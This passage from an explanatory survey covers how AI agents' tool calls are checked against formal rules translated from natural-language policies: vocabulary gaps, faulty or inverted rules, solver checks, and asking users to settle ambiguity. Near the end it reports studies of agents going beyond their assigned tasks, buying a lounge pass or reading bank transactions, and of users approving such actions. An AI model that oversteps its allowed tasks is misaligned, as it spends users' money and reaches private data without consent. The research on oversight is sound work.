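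3. Have a language model translate each clause into a rule that uses this vocabulary.
4. Check the rules with software, for example for syntax errors and contradictions.
5. Return the errors to the model for repair.
6. Have a person review the result.

The clause about approval might become:

```
amount > 2000 and not is_rent   implies   owner_approved
```

The rent exception can be translated exactly only if the vocabulary includes `is_rent`. Without it, the model has to either drop the exception, so that rent payments need approval, or approximate it, perhaps by looking for "Properties" in the payee's name. A fraudster could then avoid approval by choosing such a name.

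Gaps in the formal vocabulary are common. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, translated rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. They found four recurring reasons why some rules were still wrong after every attempt at repair: missing vocabulary terms, nested conditions, exceptions, and numerical limits that depend on another value. Vocabulary gaps were the main limitation of *NeuroSTAR* (2026), a system that translates requirements into temporal logic, when it translated driving law.

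A vocabulary can also have too many terms. If the model calls the owner's consent `owner_approved` in one clause and `approval_given` in another, recording her approval under one name has no effect on a rule that tests the other.

### Four attempts at an airline policy

Winston and colleagues describe four ways of translating the airline policy in *τ²-Bench* into formal rules. They first asked a language model to write the solver's input directly. The output had syntax errors, undefined symbols and incomplete rules, and it consistently failed on realistic policies.

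They then sent Z3's error messages back to the model for repair. This produced 50 to 60 lines of code that ran but lacked many essential rules. The repairs fixed the syntax but didn't add the missing rules, because Z3 only reports errors that stop the program from running, such as an undefined symbol, and a missing rule doesn't stop it.

The third attempt used AWS's Automated Reasoning tool, which wrote around 600 lines. A language-model judge estimated that these covered about 95% of the policy. Coverage is a poor guide to correctness, because a rule can cover a clause and still be too weak. Many rules were under-constrained, including the 24-hour cancellation rule, which never blocked a cancellation.

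Winston and colleagues produced their final version by giving the AWS tool added instructions that stressed strict rules, then editing its output by hand. They defined missing variables, converted timestamps so that the solver could compare them, and ran the benchmark to find rules that were still too loose. They concluded that a person has to review the translation for completeness.

### AWS's two translations

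Automated Reasoning checks, a tool from AWS, tests what a chatbot tells people about a policy. Before the chatbot is deployed, a model translates the policy document into rules. Then, each time the chatbot answers a question, several models translate the question and answer into the vocabulary of those rules, and an SMT solver compares the result with the rules.

*Prove It, Part 2* (Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lender whose policy requires at least 20% down for a conventional mortgage. A chatbot tells a customer that $30,000 down on a $350,000 house qualifies. The models extract the two amounts and the type of mortgage, the solver computes a down payment of 8.57%, and the service marks the answer "invalid". Buliani and colleagues consider the variable descriptions the most important influence on accuracy, because the models use them to match a customer's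 words to the vocabulary.

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) reports that its method "exceeds 99% soundness". A revised version of the paper, by An, Bayless and colleagues, gives the counts behind this figure. The researchers took questions and answers about 59 documents and made some of the answers wrong, for example by removing a condition or negating a claim. They then ran the method three times on each of the resulting 563 examples.

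| | Service approved it | Service did not approve it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer was correct | 169 | 962 |
| Answer was not correct | 10 | 548 |

Three different measures follow from this table:

- **Soundness** is the share of all decisions that were not false approvals: 1 − 10/1,689 = 99.4%.
- **Precision** is the share of approvals that were right: 169/179 = 94.4%.
- **Recall** is the share of correct answers that the service approved: 169/1,131 = 14.9%.

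A service that approved nothing would score 100% on soundness, so a soundness score means little without recall. Buliani and colleagues write that over 99% of the answers marked "valid" were correct. That describes precision, but precision in the table is 94.4%, so about one in 18 approvals was wrong.

The service is conservative even with a single translation, with a recall of 28.0% and a soundness of 98.4%. Requiring three translations to agree cut false approvals from 27 to 10 but roughly halved recall. An and colleagues argue that this tradeoff is acceptable because a chatbot can revise a rejected answer or pass the customer to a person. On policies from six businesses, where people had reviewed the translated rules, the share of answers marked valid rose from 9% to 46% after three rounds of revision.

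These figures measure verdicts on answers, not the share of policy rules that the tool translated correctly, and an error in either translation can change a verdict. The soundness, precision and recall figures also come from rules that nobody had reviewed. None of the figures measures decisions on tool calls. An amount in a tool call is already in a named field, so a checker for the firm's payments could skip the second translation but would still depend on the first.

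Reviewing the rules helped in a small case study of Ryanair's refund policy. Before the review, the service approved 11 of 44 correct statements and 2 of 18 other statements. Afterward, it approved 20 of the 44 and none of the 18. The review took several hours. The reviewers used about two thirds of the tests during it, so the improvement may be smaller on new questions. Some of the problems were in the policy itself. For example, it offers a possible refund for a five-hour delay without making clear whether a passenger who flew anyway can claim one, and only the airline can settle that.

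To make such reviews easier, the tool uses fixed templates to show each rule in plain English, because a language model's paraphrase could add errors. It can also use the solver to generate test cases. Reviewing a long document is still a large job, since the tool produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables from one 274-page document.

### A smaller vocabulary and stricter checks

NOMOS, the system by Yu and colleagues whose payee rule appeared earlier, gives the model much less freedom. People write the conditions in advance, 34 of them for three customer-service domains. For each clause, the model can only fill in a form with the tools to block and the condition for blocking them. In an earlier version, the model wrote rules freely, and some were reversed, blocking what the policy allowed. Yu and colleagues report that this kind of error disappeared once the model had to use the form.

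Each condition comes with a list of the tools that can change whether it holds and a list of the parameters it uses. These lists and the tools' schemas are enough to find several kinds of broken rules without a solver.

The model translates the policy five times because its output varies, and a rule is kept only if it appears in at least three of the translations. The table shows what happened to the rules the model proposed.

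| | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed in five runs | 79 | 53 |
| Rejected: applied to every tool, with no way to narrow it | 11 | 2 |
| Rejected: read a parameter the tool doesn't have | 8 | 0 |
| Rejected: no tool could ever lift the block | 5 | 0 |
| Rejected: too few votes | 3 | 1 |
| Merged as duplicates | 42 | 45 |
| Enforced | 10 | 5 |

More than half of the drop from 79 rules to 10 comes from removing duplicates, since five translations of one clause should give the same rule five times. Structural faults occurred in 29 of the 79 airline candidates (37%) and 7 of the 53 retail candidates (13%), counting both the rules that the software repaired and those it rejected.

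One of the repaired rules came from a sentence in the retail policy that tells the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation, by email or by name and zip code. The model turned it into this:

```
block:  every tool
when:   the customer is not signed in
```

The agent signs a customer in by calling `find_user_id_by_email` or `find_user_id_by_name_zip`. The rule blocked both calls until the customer had signed in, so no conversation could get past its first step. A human employee would understand that these calls are exempt, but a checker applies the rule exactly as written.

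The software finds this error by checking whether a rule blocks any of the tools that can lift the block. If so, it removes those tools from the rule's blocked set. The repaired rule blocks ten retail tools until the customer signs in but leaves the two sign-in tools open.

Voting doesn't remove this error. When Yu and colleagues ran a separate translation with only this check switched off, the faulty rule won a majority of the votes and would have been used. With all the checks and the vote switched off, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work.

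A larger model made similar mistakes. It proposed a rule that every airline tool require the customer to sign in, although the airline has no sign-in tool. The rule would have blocked every call, but the software removed it when loading the rules.

The check examines each rule separately, so it can miss two rules that block each other. Suppose the firm's agent may not request approval until it has matched the invoice to an order, and may not match the invoice until the owner has approved it. Either rule would work alone, but together they stop every payment. Software could detect this by starting with the tools the agent can call immediately and repeatedly adding the tools they unlock. The agent can never call any tool that is still missing when nothing more can be added.

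### A working rule with the wrong meaning

A rule can pass all these checks and still have the wrong meaning. The policy for a phone company's agent includes the clause "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request." During development, NOMOS translated this clause into a ban on sending a payment request while the customer has an overdue bill, which is the only time the agent should send one.

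The structural checks found nothing wrong because the condition is in the vocabulary, the tool exists, the parameters match, and the rule doesn't block a tool needed to lift it. The correct rule, which would block a request when no bill is overdue, would pass the same checks. Telling the two rules apart would require interpreting the clause.

Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying recorded conversations. They took conversations from before any rules were in force, kept those in which the agent completed its task, and counted the tool calls the new rules would have blocked. A good rule should seldom block calls in these conversations.

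The ban refused 47 of 49 payment requests (95.9%). The same condition controlled a tool that resumes a suspended phone line, where it refused none of 44 calls. The software flags a rule for a particular tool if the rule refuses at least 90% of that tool's calls, so it flagged the ban for payment requests and kept the condition for phone lines. Removing the condition everywhere would have discarded a useful safeguard. The replay doesn't call a language model, and it needs no new test cases if the firm already has recordings.

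A rule with a high refusal rate may still be correct. In the airline runs, the rule requiring confirmation refused 5 of 6 bookings, mostly because the agent had made several changes after a single "yes". The benchmark counted those runs as successes, but the policy arguably requires a new confirmation for each change.

The replay also misses subtler errors that stay below the 90% threshold. One airline clause forbids changes to basic economy flights, and NOMOS compiled it into a rule that blocks the tool for changing flights. Agents use the same tool to upgrade a passenger's cabin, which the policy allows even for basic economy. The replay did not flag the rule, but Yu and colleagues later found four upgrades that it would have wrongly refused.

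Replaying successful runs is even less help in finding a rule that allows too much, because such a rule won't block any of them. Replaying known violations would be a better test. Successful runs don't reveal missing rules either. NOMOS extracted rules from only 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 in retail. Since it allows any call that no rule blocks, a clause without a rule has no effect. Of the 40 violations that remained in the retail tests, 21 fell under two clauses that NOMOS had not translated, one on where refunds may go and one on exchanging an item for itself.

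### Finding faults without knowing the intent

A solver can find many faults from the rules alone, regardless of what the author meant. It does this by trying to construct a case that should exist if the rules make sense. In the table, "unsat" means that no such case exists and the rules have the fault.

| Fault | Example at the firm | Case the solver tries to find |
|---|---|---|
| A rule never applies | block payments above $5,000 and below $1,000 | a payment that meets the condition |
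| Two rules contradict each other | pay new suppliers within a day; wait three days before paying new suppliers | a payment to a new supplier that obeys both |
| A rule is redundant | block payments above $6,000, when another rule blocks those above $5,000 | a payment that only the $6,000 rule blocks |
| A policy allows everything | allow payments above $100, and allow payments of $100 or less | a payment that the policy refuses |

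According to Buliani and colleagues, AWS checks Cedar rules for conditions that can never be true and for policies that allow everything or deny everything. Palumbo and colleagues' FORGE has similar analyses for Datalog, including one that checks whether a rule's conclusion can ever be reached. Yu and colleagues describe a system by Mondl and colleagues that runs Cedar's analyzer on each draft of a policy and uses the results to guide the next draft.

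Each result still needs interpretation. A redundant rule may be deliberate, like a second copy of the firm's spending limit in a `forbid` rule. And a contradiction often turns out to be a general rule and its exception. Ryanair's policy begins by refusing refunds to passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, and later grants refunds in special cases. AWS's tool translated two of its sentences roughly as:

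```
flight_operated and not travelled   implies   not refundable
denied_boarding                     implies   refundable
```

If the airline denies a passenger boarding and the flight then departs, both rules apply, and no value of `refundable` satisfies them. When An and colleagues tested a question about such a passenger, the service returned "impossible" and listed the two rules. A reader can recognize the second sentence as an exception and add `not denied_boarding` to the first rule's conditions. The tool had left out this condition because the two sentences are in different parts of the document, a problem An and colleagues saw repeatedly.

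A rule can be wrong without having any of the faults in the table, as with the overdue-bill rule or a spending limit with an extra zero. Finding such errors requires checking the rule against another statement of what the policy means, such as the small formal statements that a reviewer approves in AutoCedar.

### Translating back again

Software can produce a second version of a rule automatically, though it is less authoritative than a reviewer's version. Amrollahi and colleagues have a model translate a sentence into a formula, the formula back into English, and that English into a new formula. Each translation is a separate request without the conversation history of the others. An SMT solver then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent by searching for a case in which they differ.

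The obvious weakness is that the comparison never returns to the original sentence. Suppose the model translates the firm's clause about approval and drops the exception for rent:

```
amount > 2000   implies   owner_approved
```

Translating the formula faithfully back into English gives "Every payment over $2,000 needs the owner's approval," and translating that sentence gives the same formula. The two formulas agree, but both are wrong. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't catch an omission repeated in both translations. Agreement is some evidence that the formula is clear, but not that it matches the source policy.

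When the formulas differ, a model reads all four texts, decides which translation went wrong first, and requests a repair of that step. The system tries this up to three times. It raised agreement considerably on 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules:

| Rules and model | Agreed at first | Agreed after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic, Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 85.3% |
| Traffic, GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 82.7% |
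| Wildlife, Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3% | 85.7% |
| Wildlife, GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 78.9% |

GPT-5.2 was poor at locating errors. It attributed the error to the first translation in 83% of traffic repairs and 97% of wildlife repairs, largely because it was prompted to check that step first and stop at the first fault. When Claude diagnosed the errors and GPT-5.2 still translated, agreement rose to 90.7% for traffic and 94.7% for wildlife.

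Higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean higher accuracy, so the researchers also used a small language model to compare each original sentence with its back-translation. The model labeled the two as contradictory or unrelated for about 16% of the rules whose formulas agreed, and for 29% of the others. These rates are rough because the small model makes mistakes on legal language too.

One of the researchers, who has training in formal methods, judged 25 of the translations without seeing the solver's result. The translation was faithful in 13 of the 14 cases where the formulas agreed and in 8 of the 11 where they differed. Disagreement is therefore a weak sign of error, but still a reasonable way to decide what to read first, since reading only those 11 would have caught three of the four unfaithful translations in this sample.

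### Comparing independent translations

Translating the original sentence several times avoids the main weakness of the round trip, because every version starts from the source. If one model drops the exception for rent and another keeps it, a solver can find a rent payment that the two formulas treat differently. *NeuroSTAR* does this for requirements about sequences of events, using differences in meaning between the candidate formulas to guide the models toward a single answer. It reached 96.4% and 100% accuracy on two strictly filtered test sets. Its developers had to remove 48% of the original examples as ambiguous or inconsistent, which suggests that some sentences have no single correct translation.

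The versions can also take different forms. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to build tests for agents from procedural manuals. For each passage, a model writes a set of checks that a correct run must pass. Separately, the model describes the procedure as a system of states, with conditions for calling each tool. An SMT solver then searches for runs of up to 16 tool calls on which the checks and the state system disagree.

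Suppose the firm's manual requires the agent to match each invoice to an order before paying it. The model writes a check that the agent transfers $1,800 to Supplier A but omits a check for the matching step, although its description of the procedure includes that step. The solver returns a run containing only the transfer, which passes the check but breaks the procedure. Either the checks are too weak or the procedure is too strict, so a language model reads the example and proposes a repair to one of them.

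The solver then tests each check for the opposite problem. Write W for the description of the procedure and c₁, …, cₙ for the checks. For each check cⱼ, the solver asks whether

W ∧ (every check except cⱼ) ∧ ¬cⱼ

is satisfiable. If it is, the procedure allows a run that fails only this check, so the check may demand something that the manual doesn't.

Anand and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to generate 703 test cases from six manuals, one of them about 16,600 words long, and kept 285. Not all the discarded cases were wrong, since many were dropped because they still had conflicts after five rounds of repair. The researchers read every case that passed automatically. They removed 12, for reasons such as a check that required an exact wording, and found none in which the model had invented the same rule on both sides.

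That is encouraging, but the same model wrote both versions from the same passage, so they are less independent than two people's would be. If both versions had applied the firm's weekly limit to each payment, the solver would have found no conflict.

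## Checking that the rules say what the user meant

A solver can compare two formal versions of the owner's limit, but only she knows which one she meant.

### Why a proof can't settle the question

A proof shows that one formal statement follows from others, and what the owner wants isn't a formal statement. Someone could write her intent in logic and prove that the checker's rule is equivalent to the new statement, but that statement might also misstate what she wants. However many proofs the firm adds, a person still has to read a statement and judge whether it is right.

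*Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) puts this argument in terms of sets of programs, but it applies equally well to an agent's runs. Let W be the set of runs the user would accept and S the set of runs that satisfy the formal policy. Software can test whether a run is in S, but nobody can write such a test for W because only the user knows what belongs in it. A solver can therefore prove that a run is in S but not that it is in W, which is what the user cares about.

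Councilman and colleagues expect a good formal version of a good description to give S ⊇ W. The policy then allows everything the user wants and some things she doesn't, because descriptions leave details out. For example, `spent + amount <= 5000` lets the agent pay $1,200 toward the $1,900 invoice, which the owner may not want. But if she meant $5,000 after refunds, the rule also blocks some payments she would accept.

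An example from Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *FORMALJUDGE*, contains a mismatch of this kind. Their system uses a language model to break a request into facts and a solver to check how the facts combine. A user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800 and adds that, if she flies, her hotel must start on the day she arrives. The formal rule is:

```
flying   implies   checkin >= arrival
```

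This rule correctly rejects a hotel booking that starts the day before she lands, but it would also accept one that starts three days after, because it has `>=` where the request needs `=`. The solver evaluates the rule correctly in both cases. Zhou and colleagues measured their system's accuracy against the majority vote of three language models, so their results don't show how often the system matches what a user wanted.

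### Five questions about $5,000

The instruction "Don't spend more than $5,000" is ambiguous in at least five ways, each of which can change whether a given set of payments is allowed.

| Question | Case | Allowed if | Forbidden if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the limit apply to each payment or to the total? | Pay all three invoices | each payment counts separately | the payments add up, to $5,700 |
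| Does the total restart each week? | Pay $3,800 this week and $1,500 next week | it restarts on Monday | it keeps growing, to $5,300 |
| Do bank fees count? | Pay $1,800, $2,000 and $1,200, with a $25 fee each time | only the payments count, $5,000 | fees count too, $5,075 |
| Do refunds count? | Pay all three invoices after Supplier A refunds $800 | the refund lowers the total to $4,900 | only outgoing money counts, $5,700 |
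| May the agent pay part of an invoice? | Pay $1,200 of the $1,900 invoice | only the total matters | it should pay in full or ask |

A solver can find cases like these. Let G be the money that goes out and R the refunds that come in. One reading of the limit is G ≤ 5,000 and another is G − R ≤ 5,000. If the solver looks for values that satisfy the second but not the first, it can return G = 5,700 and R = 800. It can also prove that the first reading is at least as strict as the second, since refunds aren't negative, but neither result shows which reading the user meant.

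The owner may not have an answer ready either. If she has never thought about refunds, asking her prompts her to form an intention rather than revealing one she already had.

Unless someone asks the user what an ambiguous sentence means, whoever translates it picks a reading, often without noticing. Councilman and colleagues work with Ansible, a language for managing remote computers. In Ansible, an instruction to copy a file from one path to another could mean copying it within the remote machine, sending it from the controlling machine to the remote one, or fetching it from the remote machine. The researchers meant the first, but all six language models they tried sent the file from the controlling machine. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that they have understood the user.

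### Asking about concrete cases

In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) argues that the gap between what users mean and what programs do is the main obstacle to reliable AI-written code, and that narrowing it should be a research priority in its own right. Autoformalization translates a complete text, whereas intent formalization, as Lahiri defines it, starts from an incomplete request and tries to settle the points that are easiest to misread. The result may be a full specification or only a few test cases.

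People can also use test cases to measure a rule before relying on it. Lahiri calls a rule sound if it accepts the examples the user considers right, and complete if it rejects those examples once their right outcomes are replaced with wrong ones. Suppose the owner approves a run in which the agent pays $1,800 and $2,000 and then stops. The rule `amount <= 5000` accepts that run, so it passes the test for soundness. The rule still accepts the run when it is changed so that the agent also pays $1,900, so it fails the test for completeness.

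Such tests can find errors that experts miss. In one of Lahiri's examples, GPT-4 wrote a Dafny specification for finding the elements that two lists share, and expert reviewers labelled it "strong". The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists and none to appear twice. An empty result meets both conditions even when the lists share elements. Across the evaluation, automated tests exposed three specifications that the reviewers had mislabelled and two that were inconsistent.

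The tests need correct answers to compare with. *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (2026) describes a method that splits a requirement into single properties and tests each one on boundary values, but it relies on an existing source of correct answers. For the firm's limit, only the owner can supply them, so each question to the owner should settle as much as possible.

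TiCoder, a system that Lahiri and others developed, picks questions that help distinguish between possible meanings of a user's request. A language model writes several programs for the request, and TiCoder looks for inputs for which their outputs differ. It then shows the user one of these inputs with a possible output and asks whether the output is right. The user can answer yes, no or undefined. If the request is to find the shared elements of two lists, the question might be whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user answers no, TiCoder eliminates every program that keeps repeated elements.

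The firm could do the same with rules by asking the owner to decide any payment that independent translations of her sentence treat differently. A solver searching for such payments also finds boundary cases, such as the refund of exactly $500 that AWS's example rule gets wrong.

In a study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code they judged correctly from 40% to 84% and reduced their mental effort. The effect was large, but the study was small and used short benchmark problems. The method also produces no question about a mistake that every candidate shares, such as when six models all copy a file in the wrong direction. Lahiri lists other open problems, including how to rank questions by the errors their answers would prevent and how to specify software that changes things outside itself, such as by making a payment.

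### Restating the rule without seeing the request

A user who can't read a formal rule can read a plain-English version of it. That version must describe what the rule does, but a model that has just read the user's request tends to repeat the request. If a model sees both "Don't spend more than $5,000" and `amount <= 5000`, it may well write that the agent can't spend more than $5,000. A model that sees only the rule is more likely to write that each payment can be at most $5,000, which gives the user a chance to notice that the rule doesn't limit the total.

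In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with two model calls. One model describes the formal statement without seeing the requirement, and another checks whether that description matches the requirement. Unlike Amrollahi and colleagues' round trip, this method checks against the original sentence. It might have caught the inverted rule about overdue bills, since a ban on requesting payment when a bill is overdue plainly contradicts the clause it came from.

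The test set has 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal statements in four languages. In the Dafny part, every faulty statement still passes verification. Each score below is the average of the percentage of faithful statements that the method accepts and the percentage of faulty ones that it rejects.

| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model compares the requirement with the formal statement | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
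| The same, with a list of harmless rewrites and typical errors | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| Blind description, then comparison | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

Hiding the requirement from the describing model does seem to help the method catch faulty statements. When the model could see the requirement, the method caught 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points fewer of them.

However, most of the blind method's improvement over a single comparison comes from fewer false alarms. On the Lean statements, it caught 88.4% of the faulty ones, while the single comparison with the list caught 95.9%. For a payment limit, missing a faulty rule is worse than raising a false alarm. The blind method's advantage also shrinks with better models. With Gemini 3.7 Flash as the judge, a variant of the method scored within a point of the single comparison with the list.

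Restating a rule can't reveal what the user's original sentence doesn't specify. For example, the restatement "The agent may spend at most $5,000 a week" is a fair match for what the owner typed, whether or not she wanted refunds to count.

### Asking about choices the user never mentioned

Councilman and colleagues propose asking the user about details the request left out. Their system, Astrogator, expresses a request in a formal language that resembles English, so the user can confirm it. After a generated program passes verification, the system can also list the choices the program made that the request didn't cover. For instance, if a user asks for a copy of a code repository, the program might first install Git, the tool that makes the copy. The user may or may not want new software on the machine.

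At the firm, the request covers paying invoices and a limit. The agent added the choice to pay only $1,200 of an invoice, so the system would show that choice to the owner before the money moves. She wouldn't have to anticipate part payments.

On 21 programming tasks, Astrogator's verifier accepted 83% of correct programs and rejected 92% of incorrect ones. In that evaluation, it accepted any program that satisfied the formal request without asking a user about the added choices, so the results don't measure how well those questions work.

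### Stating rules by pointing

Another option is to let users state rules in terms of what they see on a screen. Vir, Chilton and colleagues (2026), in *FlowCheck*, do this for web apps that people build by describing them to a coding model. In one example, a shopper enters a promotional code and the app displays "Discount applied!", but the total doesn't change. The app's owner can click the button, the code field and the total to state that pressing the button must update the total using the code. FlowCheck translates this into:

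```
P(w(total, r(promoInput)) | A(applyPromoBtn)) = 1
```

Here `A` is the user's action, `w` means the app writes to an element, and `r` means the new value comes from another element. The 1 means this must happen on every path through the code. A program called CodeQL then analyses the app's code without running it and reports any path that breaks the rule.

Vir and colleagues had three AI systems build four apps each to see what such rules would need to cover. They found 23 failures, 11 of which FlowCheck's language could fully express. They then planted 30 errors in four other apps. FlowCheck found all 30 with no false alarms, while the best language model found 26. Models sometimes identified an error but then classified it as intentional.

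The comparison favors FlowCheck, because the researchers wrote rules for each app and planted errors that broke those rules. The comparison shows that the software reliably checks a stated rule. No end users took part, so it is still unknown whether they would state the right rules. Vir and colleagues plan to study this.

Pointing to a figure on screen to set a spending limit could remove some ambiguity. An owner who clicks the figure for "paid this week" and sets its maximum to $5,000 has chosen a weekly total. Whether that figure includes fees and refunds depends on the accounting software, but she can check.

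### Floors and ceilings

In AutoCedar, a system by Vatsa and colleagues, a reviewer approves many small statements instead of a whole policy. Software then uses the approved statements to calculate what the finished policy must allow and refuse.

In their main example, a musician shares a new album through a web app. Members of the band can download tracks, and so can the producer, but embargoed tracks are off limits to everybody. Fans can stream released tracks. The app refuses all other requests. AutoCedar turns the document into a policy in five steps:

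1. A model proposes the vocabulary, such as tracks, albums and bands, and the reviewer approves each item.
2. The model maps the sentences to the requests they affect. The reviewer confirms, for example, that "also" in the sentence about the producer adds a second way to download and doesn't require the producer to be in the band.
3. The model writes each sentence as a small Cedar condition. The reviewer sees it in plain English beside its source.
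4. Software combines the approved conditions into floors and ceilings.
5. A model writes the policy, and Cedar's symbolic compiler checks it against them. If a check fails, the model learns whether to tighten or loosen the policy and usually gets a counterexample.

The vocabulary can decide what "band member" means. If each user simply has a role, the condition becomes `principal.role == "band member"`, and a member of any band on the app can download this album. In the run that Vatsa and colleagues describe, the model instead linked each track to its album, each album to a band and each band to its members:

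```
resource.album.band.members.contains(principal)
```

Only members of this album's band meet this condition. The later checks could not have caught the mistake in the role version, because they all use the same vocabulary.

The approved condition for the producer, `principal.isProducer`, has the weakness that the band condition avoids. It covers anyone the app marks as a producer, whichever album they worked on. The reviewer in this run was a language model, and it approved the condition. Vatsa and colleagues use this condition to show how a later correction works. When a reviewer restricts it to the album's own producer, only the sentence about the producer needs a new condition, and the other approvals stand.

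A floor is a set of requests that the policy must allow. A ceiling is a set that contains every request the policy may allow. For downloads, they are:

```
floor 1:   in this album's band   and   not embargoed
floor 2:   a producer             and   not embargoed
ceiling:   floor 1   or   floor 2
```

The check is L ⊆ P ⊆ C, where L is everything in the floors, P is what the policy allows and C is the ceiling. Here L and C are equal because anything the document doesn't mention is refused. If a document doesn't make clear whether its list is complete, AutoCedar prompts the reviewer to clarify. To show what a failure looks like, the researchers deleted the embargo rule from the finished policy. The policy then allowed a producer outside the band to download an embargoed track. The ceiling didn't allow this, so the compiler returned that request.

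Most of the spending rules so far have been ceilings. A ceiling alone accepts a policy that refuses everything. Adding a floor rules that out, and the space between the two also shows where to ask questions. For payments to registered suppliers, the firm might write:

```
must allow:   amount = open_invoice   and   spent + amount <= 5000
may allow:    amount > 0              and   spent + amount <= 5000
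```

After the first two invoices, a payment of $1,200 meets the second condition but not the first. A solver can find it by searching for a payment that meets one condition but not the other, and the owner can then decide whether she accepts part payments. Because of the running total, the firm would need something other than plain Cedar, but the method would be the same.

### How well AutoCedar captured the requirements

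Vatsa and colleagues tested AutoCedar on 200 requirements for which they had reference policies. AutoCedar's policies allowed exactly the same requests as the reference in 178 cases (89.0%). GPT-6-Luna, the model AutoCedar used, matched the reference in 132 cases (66.0%) when it wrote the policies directly. A language model had written the requirements from structured specifications, so they were clearer than most real documents. Both methods would probably do worse on real documents.

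AutoCedar finished 197 of the 200 policies, and all 197 passed every formal check. Nineteen of them still differed from the reference, and passed because their floors or ceilings were wrong. In 16 of those, a floor required the policy to allow something that the reference refuses. On a separate benchmark that supplied the floors and ceilings, AutoCedar wrote a policy that satisfied them in all 221 tasks. The remaining errors therefore come from setting the floors and ceilings, which is harder than writing a policy to satisfy them.

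The researchers also used three existing collections of requirements for a course registration system, a conference management system called CyberChair and a health records system called iTrust. They turned annotated rules into requests with known answers. Each method produced its own vocabulary, and a request counted as expressible if that vocabulary could represent it.

| Collection | Requests | Direct: expressible | Direct: correct | AutoCedar: expressible | AutoCedar: correct |
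|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Course registration | 67 | 47 | 42 | 58 | 58 |
| CyberChair | 41 | 17 | 16 | 31 | 31 |
| iTrust | 208 | 189 | 51 | 181 | 179 |
| Total | 316 | 253 | 109 | 270 | 268 |

The iTrust result shows the danger of a vague vocabulary. Direct generation used broad categories that could express slightly more requests than AutoCedar's, but they lacked the distinctions needed to decide those requests, and it decided 138 wrongly.

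Vatsa and colleagues haven't yet evaluated AutoCedar with people as reviewers. In a separate study, 14 people compared extracts from the two methods' policies and preferred AutoCedar's in 82 of 98 answers. Choosing the better of two policies is easier than noticing that a single condition lets in every producer on the app.

### Whether people read what they approve

All these methods depend on someone's approval, and people often approve things they don't understand. The user on AP2's approval screen accepted an $80 maximum after asking for $50. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people, some of them familiar with formal methods, whether sets of formal rules would keep a simulated agent safe and let it finish its task. On average, they were right 45% of the time. They did worst on the faulty rules because they tended to approve.

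Frequent requests for approval make user review less reliable. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear.

Plain language doesn't solve the problem by itself. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond its assigned tasks, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading bank transactions. One group first set rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

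Participants who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. When the agent asked about actions beyond its tasks, they approved 133 of 199 requests (67%). People who had set no rules and decided on each action individually approved 40% of such requests. Both groups felt equally in control. The two designs differed in several ways, so the comparison can't show what caused the difference in approvals, and no real money was at stake. Some participants may also have wanted the extra actions, since a traveller may decide she would like the lounge pass after all.

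Lahiri would answer this kind of objection by arguing that a few well-chosen cases are easier to judge than a rule, and the TiCoder study supports that. Yan's results complicate this claim, because the participants were also judging concrete actions in plain language. The outcome seems to depend on how someone chooses the cases and words the question. TiCoder presents a case only where plausible interpretations differ, and the user decides which outcome is right. A permission prompt interrupts a task the user wants finished, and choosing "allow" is the quickest way to continue.

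None of these studies compares the two ways of asking about the same spending rule, so asking a few good questions is promising but unproven. Yan similarly suggests showing people typical actions that a rule would affect before they choose it.

The firm's owner could answer the five questions in the table above in a couple of minutes, and she would need to do so only once per rule, not once per payment. Each question should offer two outcomes, such as paying all three invoices or stopping after two, with no default answer. The list could also include a case with an obvious answer, such as a single payment of $50,000. If she approves it, the firm shouldn't rely on her other answers.

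## Measuring whether the check works

Suppose the firm has installed a checker, or the owner is reading a paper about one, and she wants to know how well it works. One number can't tell her, since a checker that refuses every call has a perfect safety record. A useful test runs the agent on the same tasks with and without the checker, several times each, and records every call the agent proposed, whether the call ran and why the checker refused it. The records should answer five questions:

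1. How many of the calls that ran broke a rule, judged by rules that someone else wrote?
2. How many legitimate calls did the checker refuse?
3. How many tasks did the agent complete, and how many of those without breaking a rule?
4. How often does the agent succeed every time it tries the same task?
5. How much time and money does checking add?

### Whose rules count the violations

Suppose the firm's checker enforces `amount <= 5000` and the agent pays all three invoices. The table shows how the payments score, first under that rule and then under the owner's weekly limit.

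| Payment | Total so far | Enforced rule: each payment at most $5,000 | Owner's rule: total at most $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,800 | $1,800 | obeys | obeys |
| $2,000 | $3,800 | obeys | obeys |
| $1,900 | $5,700 | obeys | breaks |
| Violations | | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

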